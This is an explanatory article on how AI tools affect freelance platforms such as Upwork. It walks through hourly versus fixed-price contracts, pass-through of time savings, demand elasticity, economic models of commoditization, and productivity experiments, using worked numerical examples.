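# How AI tools change freelance work: hourly contracts, pricing and demand

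## How freelance knowledge work is hired and paid for

Freelance knowledge workers are self-employed people who do skilled work mostly at a computer, such as programming, design, writing, translation or data analysis. Clients pay for either their time or a finished result, and the two sides agree on a price for each contract. Since late 2022, generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request, has shortened many of these tasks. Some clients now use it for work they would once have sent to a freelancer. How much these changes affect prices and incomes depends partly on how freelancers are hired and paid.

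Much freelance knowledge work is sold through online platforms, which match clients with freelancers, hold the payment while the work is under way and keep a share of it. Upwork, a large American platform, is a convenient example because it publishes detailed rules and researchers have collected records of millions of its contracts.

### One job from post to rating

Suppose a small firm wants a Spanish version of a 20-page English document within a week. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, describe two ways to begin: the firm can post the job and wait for proposals, or search freelancers' profiles and invite particular people to apply. A profile carries a title, a description, skill tags, education, past employment, a portfolio, ratings from earlier clients and a posted hourly rate, which the freelancer shows before any hire. Because the translation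 does not exist yet, the firm has to guess at its quality from signals, which are things it can see before hiring.

Freelancers on Upwork bid for jobs with tokens called Connects, which cost $0.15 each according to Upwork's *About Connects*. Each job post shows how many Connects a proposal takes. That number can change while the post is live, depending on the size of the project and the demand for it, and freelancers can add Connects to try for a more prominent place in the client's list. Answering an invitation or accepting a direct offer takes no Connects. If a proposal takes 12 Connects (an invented figure), it costs $1.80, and a translator who wins one job in twenty spends $36 on bids for each job won.

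Say the firm picks a translator who asked for $400. It pays the $400 into escrow, an account from which Upwork releases money once the client approves the work. After the translator delivers, the firm has 14 days to approve the work or ask for changes. If it does neither, the translator gets the money. On a longer project, the two sides can split the work into milestones, each with its own deposit. If they disagree over money in escrow, they can go to an arbitrator for a fee. If only one side will pay the fee, Upwork gives that side the money.

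The client and the translator then rate each other. Under the rules in Upwork's *Leave Feedback on a Contract*, the client gives one to five stars and can add a comment, and neither side sees the other's review until both have written one or 14 days have passed. Clients used to give a second, private rating, which Upwork dropped after clients complained that two ratings were confusing. Upwork also calculates a Job Success Score for each freelancer from client feedback, the reasons why contracts ended and the length of client relationships, giving more weight to better-paid jobs. It calculates the score over the last 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the highest. Upwork calls 90% excellent and warns freelancers below 79% that they may struggle to win new clients. The next client to look at the translator's profile sees all of this and can use it in deciding whom to hire.

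### Hours or a fixed sum

The translator worked on a fixed-price contract, under which the client pays an agreed sum for a defined result, however long it takes. Under an hourly contract, the client pays an agreed rate for each recorded hour. In Siddiq and Zhang's Upwork sample, 61% of contracts were fixed-price and 39% hourly. A one-day logo job and a year-long programming job each count once in these shares, so they are weak evidence of which type clients spend more on.

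Upwork's *Hourly vs. Fixed-Rate Projects* recommends a fixed price when the client can describe the result in advance, and an hourly contract when the work is open-ended or likely to change. Large corporate clients on Upwork's Enterprise plan get hourly contracts by default, according to Upwork's *Decide between hourly and fixed-price contract*.

On hourly contracts, Upwork counts the hours with a desktop app that the freelancer switches on while working. The app takes six screenshots an hour and, for each ten-minute segment, counts mouse clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, though Upwork says it does not record what the person typed. The client can read these records in a work diary. Each Monday Upwork bills the client for the previous week's hours. The client has until Friday to object, and the freelancer receives the money on the following Wednesday.

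Freelancers can also enter hours by hand if the client allows it, but Upwork's *How Hourly Payment Protection works for freelancers* excludes manual entries from protection, along with idle segments, hours over the weekly limit and segments without a proper note of what the freelancer was doing. In a dispute, an Upwork specialist reviews the work diary and decides. Upwork's *How to file a dispute about a freelancer's hours* allows clients to contest the hours but not the quality of the work. The system therefore checks that someone was active at a computer on something related to the job. Upwork acknowledges that phone calls may not show up in the diary, and the same is presumably true of time spent thinking or waiting for an AI tool to finish.

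The two contract types put the risk of a bad estimate on different people. Suppose both sides expect the translation to take 10 hours, but it takes 16. The effective hourly rate in the table is the pay for the job, before fees, divided by the hours actually worked.

| | 10 hours, as planned | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $400: client pays | $400 | $400 |
| Fixed price of $400: effective hourly rate | $40 | $25 |
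| Hourly contract at $40: client pays | $400 | $640 |
| Hourly contract at $40: effective hourly rate | $40 | $40 |

The translator absorbs the overrun under a fixed price, while the client pays for it under an hourly contract. A weekly limit shifts some of it back to the translator. If the client capped the week at 12 hours, the translator could bill only $480 for 16 hours of work, an effective rate of $30. Upwork has no need to record hours on fixed-price contracts, which make up most of that sample, so only the freelancer knows the effective hourly rate on them. This will matter a good deal when AI changes the number of hours a job takes.

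Both sides pay the platform. Upwork takes between 0% and 15% of the freelancer's earnings, a rate it sets for each contract and fixes once someone sends the proposal or offer. It charges clients up to 7.99% on the free Basic plan, or 3% for eligible US clients who pay by bank account, according to Upwork. If the translator's fee is 10% and the client's is 7.99%, the firm in the example pays $431.96, the translator keeps $360 and Upwork keeps $71.96, about a sixth of what the firm spent. To take home $20 an hour after a 10% fee, a freelancer has to charge $22.22 ($20 divided by 0.9). The variable fee is fairly new. Upwork charged freelancers a flat 10% from the start of 2024, so a freelancer's take-home pay may have changed since then even where the price to the client did not.

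### Three ways AI enters the market

One way AI can enter a translation job is through the translator, who may have a program draft the Spanish text and then correct the draft. The firm then receives AI-assisted work, meaning work that a person delivers after using AI for part of it, and the job takes fewer hours. This is common. Recruiting Headlines' *The Rise of the Independent Workforce* reports that 74% of US independent workers said in 2025 that they used generative AI.

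Translators who avoid AI may still face more bids, or cheaper ones, from rivals who use it. Someone who works slowly, or who would not have dared to bid on a 20-page document, can now offer to translate one by the next day for less.

A firm may use an AI tool and never post the job, or it may post a smaller job in which a freelancer only checks the tool's draft.

These routes are hard to tell apart in hiring records. If a translator wins fewer contracts, the cause could be cheaper rivals or clients who stopped posting jobs. The numbers of job posts and bids per post would help to separate the two, but Siddiq and Zhang, for instance, observe hires but not job posts or bids.

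The effect also depends on the kind of AI. A chat assistant answers one request at a time. It can speed up parts of a job, but a person has to decide what to ask, check the answers and fit them together. An AI agent carries out a task of many steps with little human help. For example, it can open files, write code, run it and try again if it fails. Because an agent can attempt a whole job, and a client can brief one much as they would a freelancer, agents probably make the most difference to the third route, where the client doesn't hire anyone.

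OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chat assistant that brought generative AI to the general public, on November 30, 2022, and researchers commonly compare freelance work before and after that date. The cutoff is slightly less exact for designers, because image generators had opened to the public some months earlier. Agents came into wide use later, mostly from 2025, so platform data that stop in 2023 or 2024 show the effect of assistants, not agents. Siddiq and Zhang's data include contracts up to March 2026, and they report the last four quarters separately.

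### Exposure scores and difference-in-differences

A before-and-after comparison of job counts cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a recession, a change in interest rates or a pandemic. By its own count in *Freelancer-Studie 2026* (2026), the German platform freelance.de listed 97,400 projects in 2022 and 56,000 in 2025, a drop of 43% as AI tools spread. But the same count fell by more than a fifth between 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and was back above its 2019 level in 2021.

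Researchers therefore compare freelancers whose work AI can do with freelancers whose work it mostly cannot. They sort them by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could do or speed up. Siddiq and Zhang use scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Each score is the share of an occupation's tasks for which access to a language model alone could at least halve the time needed without lowering quality. On Upwork, photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. Because the scores cover occupations rather than Upwork's job categories, Siddiq and Zhang had a language model match each of 102 subcategories to the occupation closest in meaning, which must add some error.

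In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) object that scores of this type measure whether automation is technically feasible and ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely it is and how fast it happens. A score of 0.80 therefore does not mean that AI has taken 80% of the work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also think it unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers. A translator with a high score might finish twice as many jobs or lose all their work.

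This comparison is called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected group over the same period. Suppose clients post 100 jobs a month in exposed fields before ChatGPT and 80 afterwards, while posts in unexposed fields fall from 100 to 95. Whatever caused the fall in unexposed fields presumably reduced exposed jobs too, so the estimated effect is (80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −15 jobs a month. Many researchers work with logarithms and would report the same data as a fall of about 16%, since 80 is 84% of the 95 jobs that would otherwise have been posted.

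The estimate assumes that exposed and unexposed fields would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can look at the years before the release. If the two groups were already drifting apart in 2021, the estimate is suspect. Even if they weren't, some other shock could still have hit translators and not photographers in early 2023.

This method has two more weaknesses. If translators who lose work start bidding on unexposed jobs, they add competition there, and the gap between the two groups no longer measures the effect on translators alone. The method also measures only the effect on exposed fields relative to unexposed ones. If AI caused the fall of 5 in the unexposed fields, the true loss in exposed fields is 20, and the calculation understates it by 5.

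Siddiq and Zhang compare workers across the whole range of scores, before and after the release, to test whether clients in more exposed fields now give more weight to price and less to a freelancer's record.

### Whom the platform records leave out

Platforms produce evidence quickly because contracts are short and are dated automatically. A firm may take years to decide that it no longer needs a salaried translator, while a client on Upwork decides whether to hire one for each document and can choose among many people offering similar services at different prices. Official statistics take much longer. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics asked households about app-based work in July 2023 but left the answers out of its main release, planning to publish them later.

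The samples have gaps. Siddiq and Zhang started from the 201,857 profiles that a client could find by searching Upwork in March 2026, and kept 49,610 people who had opened a contract in 2022 and listed a job category. This excludes anyone who joined after 2022 and anyone who had closed an account before March 2026. If AI drove some translators off the platform for good, the sample leaves out the people it hurt most, and the measured losses are probably too small. Because everyone in the sample was active in 2022, average activity was also likely to fall afterwards even without AI, which is another reason a comparison group is needed.

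The larger gap is the freelance work that happens off platforms. Surveys disagree about how much there is. MBO Partners' *How Online Talent Platforms are Reshaping Independent Work* puts the share of US independent professionals serving businesses who use such platforms at 63% in 2025, up from 37% in 2020, but MBO Partners runs a marketplace and has an interest in the trend. An earlier survey, covered in Freelance Informer's *Word of mouth still top way to land freelance work*, found that 67% of independent professionals got work through referrals and reputation and only 29% through marketplaces. Ruul's *The Freelance Economy Report 2026*, a compilation by a company that sells invoicing services to freelancers, attributes 33% of clients to platforms, 23% to personal networks, 16% to staffing agencies and 14% to referrals. The exact figures are not very reliable, but even the higher estimates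 of platform use leave out a large part of the market.

Freelance work found outside platforms is often different. *Ireland's Project Economy 2025* (Burke, Fu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 841 full-time, highly skilled contractors, of whom 75% worked on projects, 11% on single tasks or gigs, and the rest on both. The project contractors averaged €587 a day and the gig contractors €442. Platforms also differ from one another. The freelancers in *Freelancer-Studie 2026* charge an average of €101.70 an hour, and 63% of them have more than 20 years of work experience. Staffing agencies post projects on freelance.de alongside ordinary companies. Upwork's minimum rate is $3 an hour.

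Repeat business may be the most important difference. More than three-quarters of the invoices that freelancers sent through Ruul in 2025 went to a client they had billed before. These clients already know the freelancer's work, so they have little need to judge it by star ratings or a posted rate. AI may well change prices for repeat clients more slowly than prices on Upwork, where a dozen rival bids can arrive within an hour.

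## What faster work does to hourly and fixed prices: the theory

Suppose a small firm hires a freelance programmer to add a booking page to its website. The job takes 10 hours at $60 an hour, so it costs $600. The programmer then starts using an AI assistant and builds an equally good booking page for the next client in 5 hours.

On an hourly contract the bill falls to $300, because the programmer still earns $60 an hour but works half as many hours. If a fixed price stays at $600, the programmer's effective hourly rate rises to $120. Before any renegotiation, then, the client gets the whole saving under an hourly contract, and the programmer gets it under a fixed price.

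Most measured savings are smaller than this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review that found productivity gains of 20–60% in most controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments at real workplaces. If a 30% gain means 30% more work done per hour, the booking page takes 7.7 hours and the hourly bill is $462. With a 15% gain, it takes 8.7 hours and the bill is $522. AI agents that attempt the whole job may save more. The example halves the time to keep the sums simple, but the reasoning is the same for smaller savings.

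### Who keeps the saving

The fixed price may fall below $600. Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches the client as a lower price. Here the saving is 5 hours at $60, or $300, so with pass-through r the fixed price becomes 600 − 300r dollars and the effective hourly rate becomes 120 − 60r dollars. If the programmer passes on half the saving, the client pays $450 for the page and the programmer earns $90 an hour. With full pass-through, the price is $300 and the programmer earns $60 an hour, the same as on the hourly contract.

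Hourly prices can also change. If the programmer raises the rate to $90, the bill is $450, the same as with half pass-through on a fixed price. The type of contract therefore determines who gets the saving at first, but renegotiation can change that. Raising an hourly rate is harder than keeping a fixed price, though, because a client comparing profiles can see that one programmer charges $120 an hour and another $60, but not that the first needs half the time.

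How far the price falls depends largely on how many rivals have the same tool. If every other bidder needs 10 hours and asks for $600, a programmer who needs only 5 hours with AI can bid $590 and keep nearly all the saving. Once a second bidder can also finish in 5 hours, each gains by undercutting the other, and the price falls toward $300. This assumes the client considers the two bidders equally good and neither can find better-paid work elsewhere. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, similarly concludes that once clients have the same AI tools as freelancers, prices come to reflect the shorter working time.

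The contract also affects whether a freelancer wants the tool. Suppose it costs the programmer $20 per job. On a fixed price of $600, a programmer who uses it keeps $580 and gains five free hours. On an hourly contract, the programmer gains the same five hours but keeps only $280, and has to earn $64 in each of those hours to get back to $600. A programmer with enough other clients might manage that, but one with no other work earns more without the tool.

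### Whether clients buy more

If pages become cheaper, clients may order more of them. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity e, halving the price multiplies the number of jobs by 2^e. Each job now takes half the time, so total hours are multiplied by 2^(e−1). They fall by 29% if e is 0.5, stay the same if e is 1 and double if e is 2.

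That calculation assumes freelancers pass the full saving on to clients. If they keep some of it, the price falls by less and clients order fewer extra pages. The table shows total paid hours per month in a market that started with 100 booking pages, or 1,000 hours.

| Price after AI | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 (no pass-through) | 500 hours | 500 hours | 500 hours |
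| $450 (half) | 577 hours | 667 hours | 889 hours |
| $300 (full) | 707 hours | 1,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

At $450, even an elasticity of 2 leaves fewer hours of work than before. Keeping the total at 1,000 would take an elasticity of about 2.4. Freelancers may not earn less, though, because each hour now pays $90. With an elasticity of 0.5, clients spend about $52,000 a month at $450 a page and only $42,400 at $300, so freelancers as a group do better if the price stays at $450. With an elasticity of 2, they earn $80,000 at $450 and $120,000 at $300. No single freelancer can choose between these outcomes, because each one gains from undercutting the others whatever the elasticity is.

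When using something more efficiently raises its total use, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century argument about fuel. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for efficiency to raise demand for an occupation: demand has to be sensitive to price, and technology has to be a poor substitute for the workers. The factor 2^(e−1) assumes the second condition, because it counts five hours of a freelancer's time for every new page. With an elasticity of 2, clients want 400 pages a month, but if they make 200 of them without a freelancer, freelancers' total hours are back at 1,000.

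Nobody knows the elasticity for freelance work in general, and it surely varies by type of work. A firm needs only one booking page, but it may have dozens of small software ideas that were never worth $600. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) makes this argument for software as a whole but treats the size of the effect as an open empirical question. In a simulation in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), AI makes existing work cheaper and new projects easier to start at the same time, but the jobs in new projects arrive later because projects take time to develop. The simulation covers an economy of firms and founders, but a similar delay is plausible on a freelance platform. Estimates of elasticity from the first few years after ChatGPT may therefore be too low.

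Clients can also change what they ask for. A budget of $450 could reflect a lower price for the same booking page or a simpler page. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) points out that a fixed budget combines the value of the work with its scope, while an hourly contract records the hourly rate and the number of hours separately.

### When the client can do the job with AI

Now suppose the firm's owner could build the page with an AI tool instead of hiring someone. The owner's time is worth $80 an hour, and it takes 3 hours to brief the tool, test the page and correct it. The tool costs $20. There is also a 20% risk of a fault that costs $600 to repair, which adds $120 on average. The total is $240 + $20 + $120 = $380.

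The programmer needs at least $300, the value of 5 hours at $60. Any price between $300 and $380 is better for both sides than no deal, and if they split the $80 gain evenly, the price is $340, or $68 an hour. The programmer can't get the old price of $600 even if no other programmer uses AI, because the owner would reject anything above $380.

Each figure can move separately. In the table, every row changes only what it names, and the two sides always split the gain evenly.

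| Change | Client's cost with AI | Programmer's minimum | Price | Effective hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $380 | $300 | $340 | $68 |
| Client needs 2 hours | $300 | $300 | $300 | $60 |
| Risk of repair falls to 10% | $320 | $300 | $310 | $62 |
| Programmer needs 4 hours | $380 | $240 | $310 | $77.50 |
| Both of the last two | $320 | $240 | $280 | $70 |
| Repair costs $1,200 | $500 | $300 | $400 | $80 |

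Faster checking by the owner hurts the programmer most. Once the owner needs only 2 hours, hiring the programmer leaves no gain to split, and below that the firm stops hiring. A better tool for the programmer also lowers the price, but it raises the programmer's pay per hour. The last row shows why freelancers may keep work where mistakes are expensive. The client there pays partly to avoid risk, so a freelancer who also makes mistakes is worth less. If the programmer's page had a 5% chance of the original $600 fault, the owner would pay at most $350, and an even split would set the price at $325.

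The cost of checking may fall in jumps. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a model by Mert Demirer and colleagues in which AI carries out several steps in a row and a person checks only the last one. In the model, better AI can have little effect for a while and then cause an abrupt reorganization of the work. Suppose the owner's 3 hours consist of four 45-minute checks, one after each stage of the job. If the tool becomes reliable enough to run all four stages before a single check, the client's cost drops from $380 to $200 at once, and the programmer loses the job. Such chains are harder to form when the steps that AI can do are separated by human work.

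The even split is an assumption. A programmer with less bargaining power gets closer to $300, and competing bids also push the price toward $300. The calculation also assumes that both sides know the costs. An owner who wrongly believes that the repair risk is 5% will estimate the cost of using AI at $290 and refuse to pay $300 for a programmer, even though using AI would really cost $380. Clients' beliefs about what AI can do affect the price as much as its actual abilities do, which gives clients a reason to mention AI when they negotiate.

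### Choosing between hourly and fixed prices

The time saved is only one consideration in choosing a contract. In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, Bajari and Tadelis (2001) compared fixed-price contracts in private construction with cost-plus contracts, under which the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee. A fixed price gives the builder a reason to save money, but any change to the plans leads to a costly renegotiation. A cost-plus contract gives the builder little reason to save but makes changes easy. They conclude that cost-plus suits complex projects.

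Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, show that cost-plus is better for the buyer than a fixed price when (1 − τ) × L is greater than K. Here τ is the probability that the plans cover everything that comes up, so 1 − τ is the probability that something has to change. L is the extra value lost by haggling over a change under a fixed price, and K is the extra cost that arises because a builder on cost-plus has less reason to economize. (They write L and K as differences between the two contracts.) If haggling over a change to the booking page would waste $200, and hourly pay makes the programmer take an hour longer, which costs $60, then an hourly contract is better once the chance of a change exceeds 30%.

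An hourly contract resembles a cost-plus contract, since the client pays for overruns. Its incentives are somewhat worse, because a freelancer's profit is part of the hourly rate and grows with every hour billed, whereas the fee in the usual cost-plus construction contract is a fixed sum.

AI can change K, L and τ in ways that favor fixed prices. If a programmer on an hourly contract has no reason to use AI and takes 10 hours where 5 would do, K rises to $300. With L at $200, a fixed price is then better however likely changes are, provided the price reflects the 5 hours. L may also fall, because redoing a page takes less time and leaves less to argue about. Clients can use a chat assistant to write a more complete brief, which raises τ.

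But the jobs that are easiest to describe in advance are probably also the easiest to give to an AI tool. If clients stop hiring freelancers for those jobs, the remaining ones will be harder to describe, which suits hourly contracts. AI could also make working time harder to predict. If similar pages take 2 hours one week and 12 the next, freelancers would want a higher fixed price to cover the risk. The theory explains why a client chooses an hourly or a fixed-price contract, but it does not predict whether the share of hourly contracts will rise or fall.

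*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, estimates that the costs of changing plans on highway paving contracts average about 10% of the winning bid, which would be $60 on a $600 job. Among private building projects in Northern California, Bajari and colleagues found that buyers were more likely to negotiate complex projects than to put them out to bid, and tended to negotiate with larger, more experienced contractors. The researchers argue that competitive bidding suits fixed-price contracts but not cost-plus ones. On freelance platforms, this suggests that AI savings will reach clients soonest on simple fixed-price jobs with many bidders. The parallel is loose, because freelancers also bid on hourly rates.

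### Hidden speed and trust in hourly bills

The programmer on the hourly contract could also work 5 hours and bill for 10. The client still pays $600 and sees nothing unusual. Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when one side pays for effort it cannot fully observe. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe its ordinary form, in which a worker cuts corners because the person paying cannot tell. With AI, a freelancer can also do a job properly, finish early and hide the time saved. Upwork's work diary makes this harder, since the freelancer would have to look busy for five spare hours, but it cannot show whether the job needed those hours.

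This hurts honest freelancers. Suppose a client cannot tell who pads their hours, and believes that a share q of programmers bill 10 hours for a 5-hour job while the rest bill 5. The client expects to pay 300 + 300q dollars. If doing the job with AI costs $380, the client stops hiring by the hour once q exceeds about 27%, even though an honest programmer would charge only $300. Programmers who need 10 hours because they don't use AI also come under suspicion, since their bills look the same as padded ones.

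A client could insist on knowing when a freelancer uses AI, but that may backfire. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorted items into categories with the help of AI recommendations. When a human resources specialist could see how often they relied on the AI, they relied on it 14% less than the control group, and their results got worse. If freelancers reacted the same way, a client who monitored AI use on an hourly contract would pay for slower work. But the workers were worried about how an evaluator would see them, and a freelancer with a long-standing client may have less to fear.

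Repeated work reduces the problem, because a client who has bought ten booking pages knows roughly how long one takes and will notice if one programmer's bills are twice another's. Trust is most fragile on first or unusual jobs, where the client has nothing to compare the hours with.

### Caps, retainers and value-based fees

One response is to cap the hours. With a cap of 10 hours at $60, a job that takes 5 hours costs $300 and one that takes 16 costs $600. The client saves money when the work goes quickly and is protected if it overruns. The freelancer loses income on quick jobs, as under an hourly contract, and works unpaid past the cap, as under a fixed price. If a job is equally likely to take 5 or 15 hours, the freelancer earns $300 or $600, which averages $450 for 10 hours of work, or $45 an hour. To average $600 under the same cap, the freelancer would have to charge $80 an hour.

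A retainer is a regular fee, usually monthly, for agreed work or availability. Suppose a client pays $1,200 a month for two booking pages, which take a programmer 20 hours. If AI halves the time, the programmer's earnings rise from $60 to $120 an hour until the retainer comes up for renewal. If the contract instead promises 20 hours of work a month, the client can ask for four pages for the same money. A retainer also gives the freelancer a reason to skimp on quality, since extra effort earns nothing more that month. The client's main protection is the option not to renew.

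A value-based fee depends on what the work is worth to the client. If the booking page brings in $6,000 of extra profit, a 10% share pays $600 whether the page took 10 hours or 5. Economists study such arrangements as outcome-based contracts. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) explain that the best contract in theory can be hard to understand and may stop working well if its assumptions are slightly off. They therefore give much of their attention to simple contracts that pay a fixed share of the outcome, which hold up better when the person designing them knows little about the worker's options.

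A share of the extra profit is risky for the freelancer because it also depends on things they can't control, such as a recession or a bad product. If there is an even chance that the page brings in nothing, the freelancer needs a 20% share to earn the same $600 on average, and will want more if they need steady income. Both sides also have to agree on how to measure the extra profit, which is easy for sales but hard for a translation or a logo.

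Charging for value does not protect a freelancer from the client's own AI. If the owner can get the same page for $380, the owner will compare the fee with that, even if the page is worth $6,000. A value-based fee lets the freelancer keep the saving only if the client has no cheaper way to get the result.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen find a similar pattern in the pricing of AI itself. Charging per token, the unit of text that AI companies bill by, can reward wordy answers, much as hourly pay rewards long hours. A subscription can reward an AI provider for using cheaper models, as a retainer can reward a freelancer for doing less. They recommend payment by outcome, which they have so far tested mainly on the choice between AI models, where another model can grade the answers.

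### A shrinking market for cheaper work

The bargaining example had one client and one programmer. *AI and Freelancers* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2025) models a whole occupation, in which AI lowers the cost of freelancers' work and leads some clients to stop hiring. The model is meant to explain why translators on a large freelance platform lost work after ChatGPT's release while web developers gained it.

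In the model, a is the share of a job's tasks that AI can complete, from 0 to 1. A job costs a freelancer c without AI and (1 − a)c with it. There are n identical freelancers, and each decides how many jobs to take on, knowing that more jobs in the market push the price down. The price is p = S(a) − b × (total jobs), where b is how much each extra job lowers the price. S(a) is the market potential, or roughly the most any client would pay. S(a) falls as AI improves, because clients who know how to use AI do more of the work themselves.

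In the model's solution, each freelancer gets (S(a) − (1 − a)c) / (b(n + 1)) jobs. As AI improves, the freelancer's cost falls at the rate c and market potential falls at the rate |S′(a)|, the steepness of S. Freelancers get more work and more profit while their costs fall faster than market potential, and less of both once market potential falls faster. The rates are equal at one point, a*, which Qiao and colleagues call the inflection point. They call the period before it the honeymoon phase and the period after it the substitution phase.

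Suppose, as an invented example, that there are nine programmers, c is $600 (as in the booking page example), b is $10, and S(a) is 1,200 − 500a² dollars, which puts the inflection point at a = 0.6. Profit in this example is revenue minus $60 for every hour worked.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Price per job | Jobs a month per programmer | Hours a month | Monthly revenue | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
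| 0 | $660 | 6.0 | 60 | $3,960 | $360 |
| 0.3 | $494 | 7.4 | 51 | $3,627 | $540 |
| 0.6 | $318 | 7.8 | 31 | $2,480 | $608 |
| 0.9 | $134 | 7.4 | 7 | $981 | $540 |

The price keeps falling as a rises. In this model, n programmers pass on n/(n + 1) of any cost saving to clients, so nine pass on 90% and a single programmer would pass on half. Profit rises until a reaches 0.6 and then falls. Revenue in this example peaks earlier, when AI can do about 5% of the tasks. Profit can rise while revenue falls because the profit calculation includes $60 for every freed hour. A programmer who works 31 hours instead of 60 and cannot sell the other 29 is worse off even in the honeymoon phase.

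In the last row, AI can do 90% of the job, which is well past the inflection point, yet profit is still higher than it was without AI. So if an occupation gained work after ChatGPT, AI may already have passed the inflection point there, with losses since then still smaller than the earlier gains. Qiao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had probably not reached the inflection point for web development, but that doesn't follow from a net gain alone. A net loss is more informative, because in the model it can happen only after the inflection point.

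The claim of a single turning point depends on market potential falling faster and faster as AI improves. Qiao and colleagues give reasons to expect this: clients tell each other about AI, they share know-how, and companies build specialized tools once the technology is good enough. But adoption of a new technology usually slows once most people who want it have it. If market potential stopped falling so fast, the remaining freelancers could start to gain again from lower costs. The model also assumes that AI only shrinks the market, which leaves out new demand, and that the number of freelancers is fixed. If the honeymoon phase attracted new programmers, each programmer would get fewer jobs. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot predict where an occupation's inflection point lies.

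### When one freelancer is as good as another

AI can also push prices down by making freelancers easier to replace with one another, even if clients don't do the work themselves. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson model this process for employees in *The Commoditization of Labor* (2026). Their examples come mostly from fast food, warehouses and call centers, where firms have simplified tasks so that almost anyone can do them.

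In their model, a job consists of many tasks. The firm's technology determines the quality of the result for a share s of them, and the worker's know-how determines it for the rest. Output is z^s × ω^(1−s), where z is the quality of the technology and ω (omega) is the worker's skill at that job. A strong worker with ω = 2 produces twice as much as a weaker one with ω = 1 when s is 0, 41% more when s is 0.5, and only 7% more when s is 0.9. A client who paid a strong programmer $60 an hour and a weaker one $30 when s was 0 would have reason to pay the strong one only about $32 when s is 0.9, if the weaker one's price stayed the same.

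Wages can fall even if workers are not identical. As s rises, a firm with good technology becomes less picky and fills vacancies faster. Losing a worker then costs it less, so it can offer lower wages relative to what workers produce. To gauge how large the effect might be, Fukui and colleagues fitted the model to US firms in 1980 and let firms pay to standardize more of their tasks. In the model, the largest firms, those with at least 10,000 employees, raised s from 0.5 to about 0.63. Their output per worker rose by more than 25%, while their wages fell by about 8%.

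This differs from automation because every task still needs a worker. People find jobs more easily, and the jobs pay less. The client's alternative is another worker, rather than a machine as in the bargaining example above.

The share of output that goes to workers falls when firms with better technology standardize more than others. If all firms are alike and all standardize, the share does not change, because workers can also find another job more easily. The fall in the share also requires jobs that last and are costly to create, so that an unfilled position has value to the firm. When Fukui and colleagues removed that value, wages still fell with more standardization, but output per worker fell too, and workers' share rose.

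Freelance work fits these conditions only partly. A one-off booking page is not a lasting position, and posting a job costs the client very little. The technology also differs, because freelancers can buy the same AI tools as their clients. If all clients and freelancers have the same tools, the case in which all firms are alike may fit better, and the main effect might then be to move work and income from strong freelancers to weaker ones. But a client on a platform can replace a freelancer faster than an employer can replace an employee, and faster replacement is what lowers pay in the model.

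Siddiq and Zhang test for commoditization on Upwork. They use the general idea from Fukui and colleagues but not the full model, reasoning that clients may come to believe AI evens out the quality of work. This explanation does not require lasting jobs or costly entry, and it holds whether or not the belief is true.

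## Experiments on how much time AI saves paid workers

The booking page example assumed that AI halves the programmer's time. To measure the actual saving, researchers run experiments in which they randomly choose who may use AI, or for which tasks, and then compare time and quality. Because the choice is random, a large difference between the two groups is probably due to the AI. In the experiments closest to freelance work, skilled people did short technical or analytical jobs for pay. Some experiments paid by the task and others by the hour, which affects what a freelancer can learn from them.

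### A flat fee of $15 a task

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions, such as correcting a report on investing in Greece or analyzing the results of a statistical test. Most of the participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of 13 language models in a chat window. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Merali paid $15 for each task that experienced professionals graded at least 2 out of 7, and another $15 if the grade was 5 or more.

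With AI, total pay rose from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute, or from about $44 to $107 an hour. Merali attributes 53% of the gain to faster work and the rest to better grades, which earned more bonuses. The pay figures come from a regression that adjusts for profession and task. The plain averages are $1.34 a minute without AI and $2.30 with it. The gain is about a dollar a minute either way, but the plain averages give an increase of 71%, compared with the 146% that Merali reports.

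As with any fixed price, workers gained from speed only because the fee stayed at $15 however long the task took. Leaving out bonuses, their pay rose from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute. A client who knew this could have cut the fee to about $8.35 and kept pay at $0.69 a minute. The experiment had no clients who renegotiated and no rival bidders, so the result applies to a fixed-price freelancer before prices adjust.

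Average time per task fell only from 26.7 minutes without AI to 25.0 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Pay per minute rose much more because Merali calculated it for each person and then averaged the results, which gives great weight to people who finish very quickly. For example, two people who each take 25 minutes over a $15 task earn $0.60 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 45, they earn $3.00 and $0.33 a minute, an average of $1.67, although their total time is the same. A freelancer who does many tasks cares about total pay divided by total time. By that measure, the $15 fee was worth $0.56 a minute without AI and $0.60 with it. Grades improved by 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, which is firmer evidence that AI helped.

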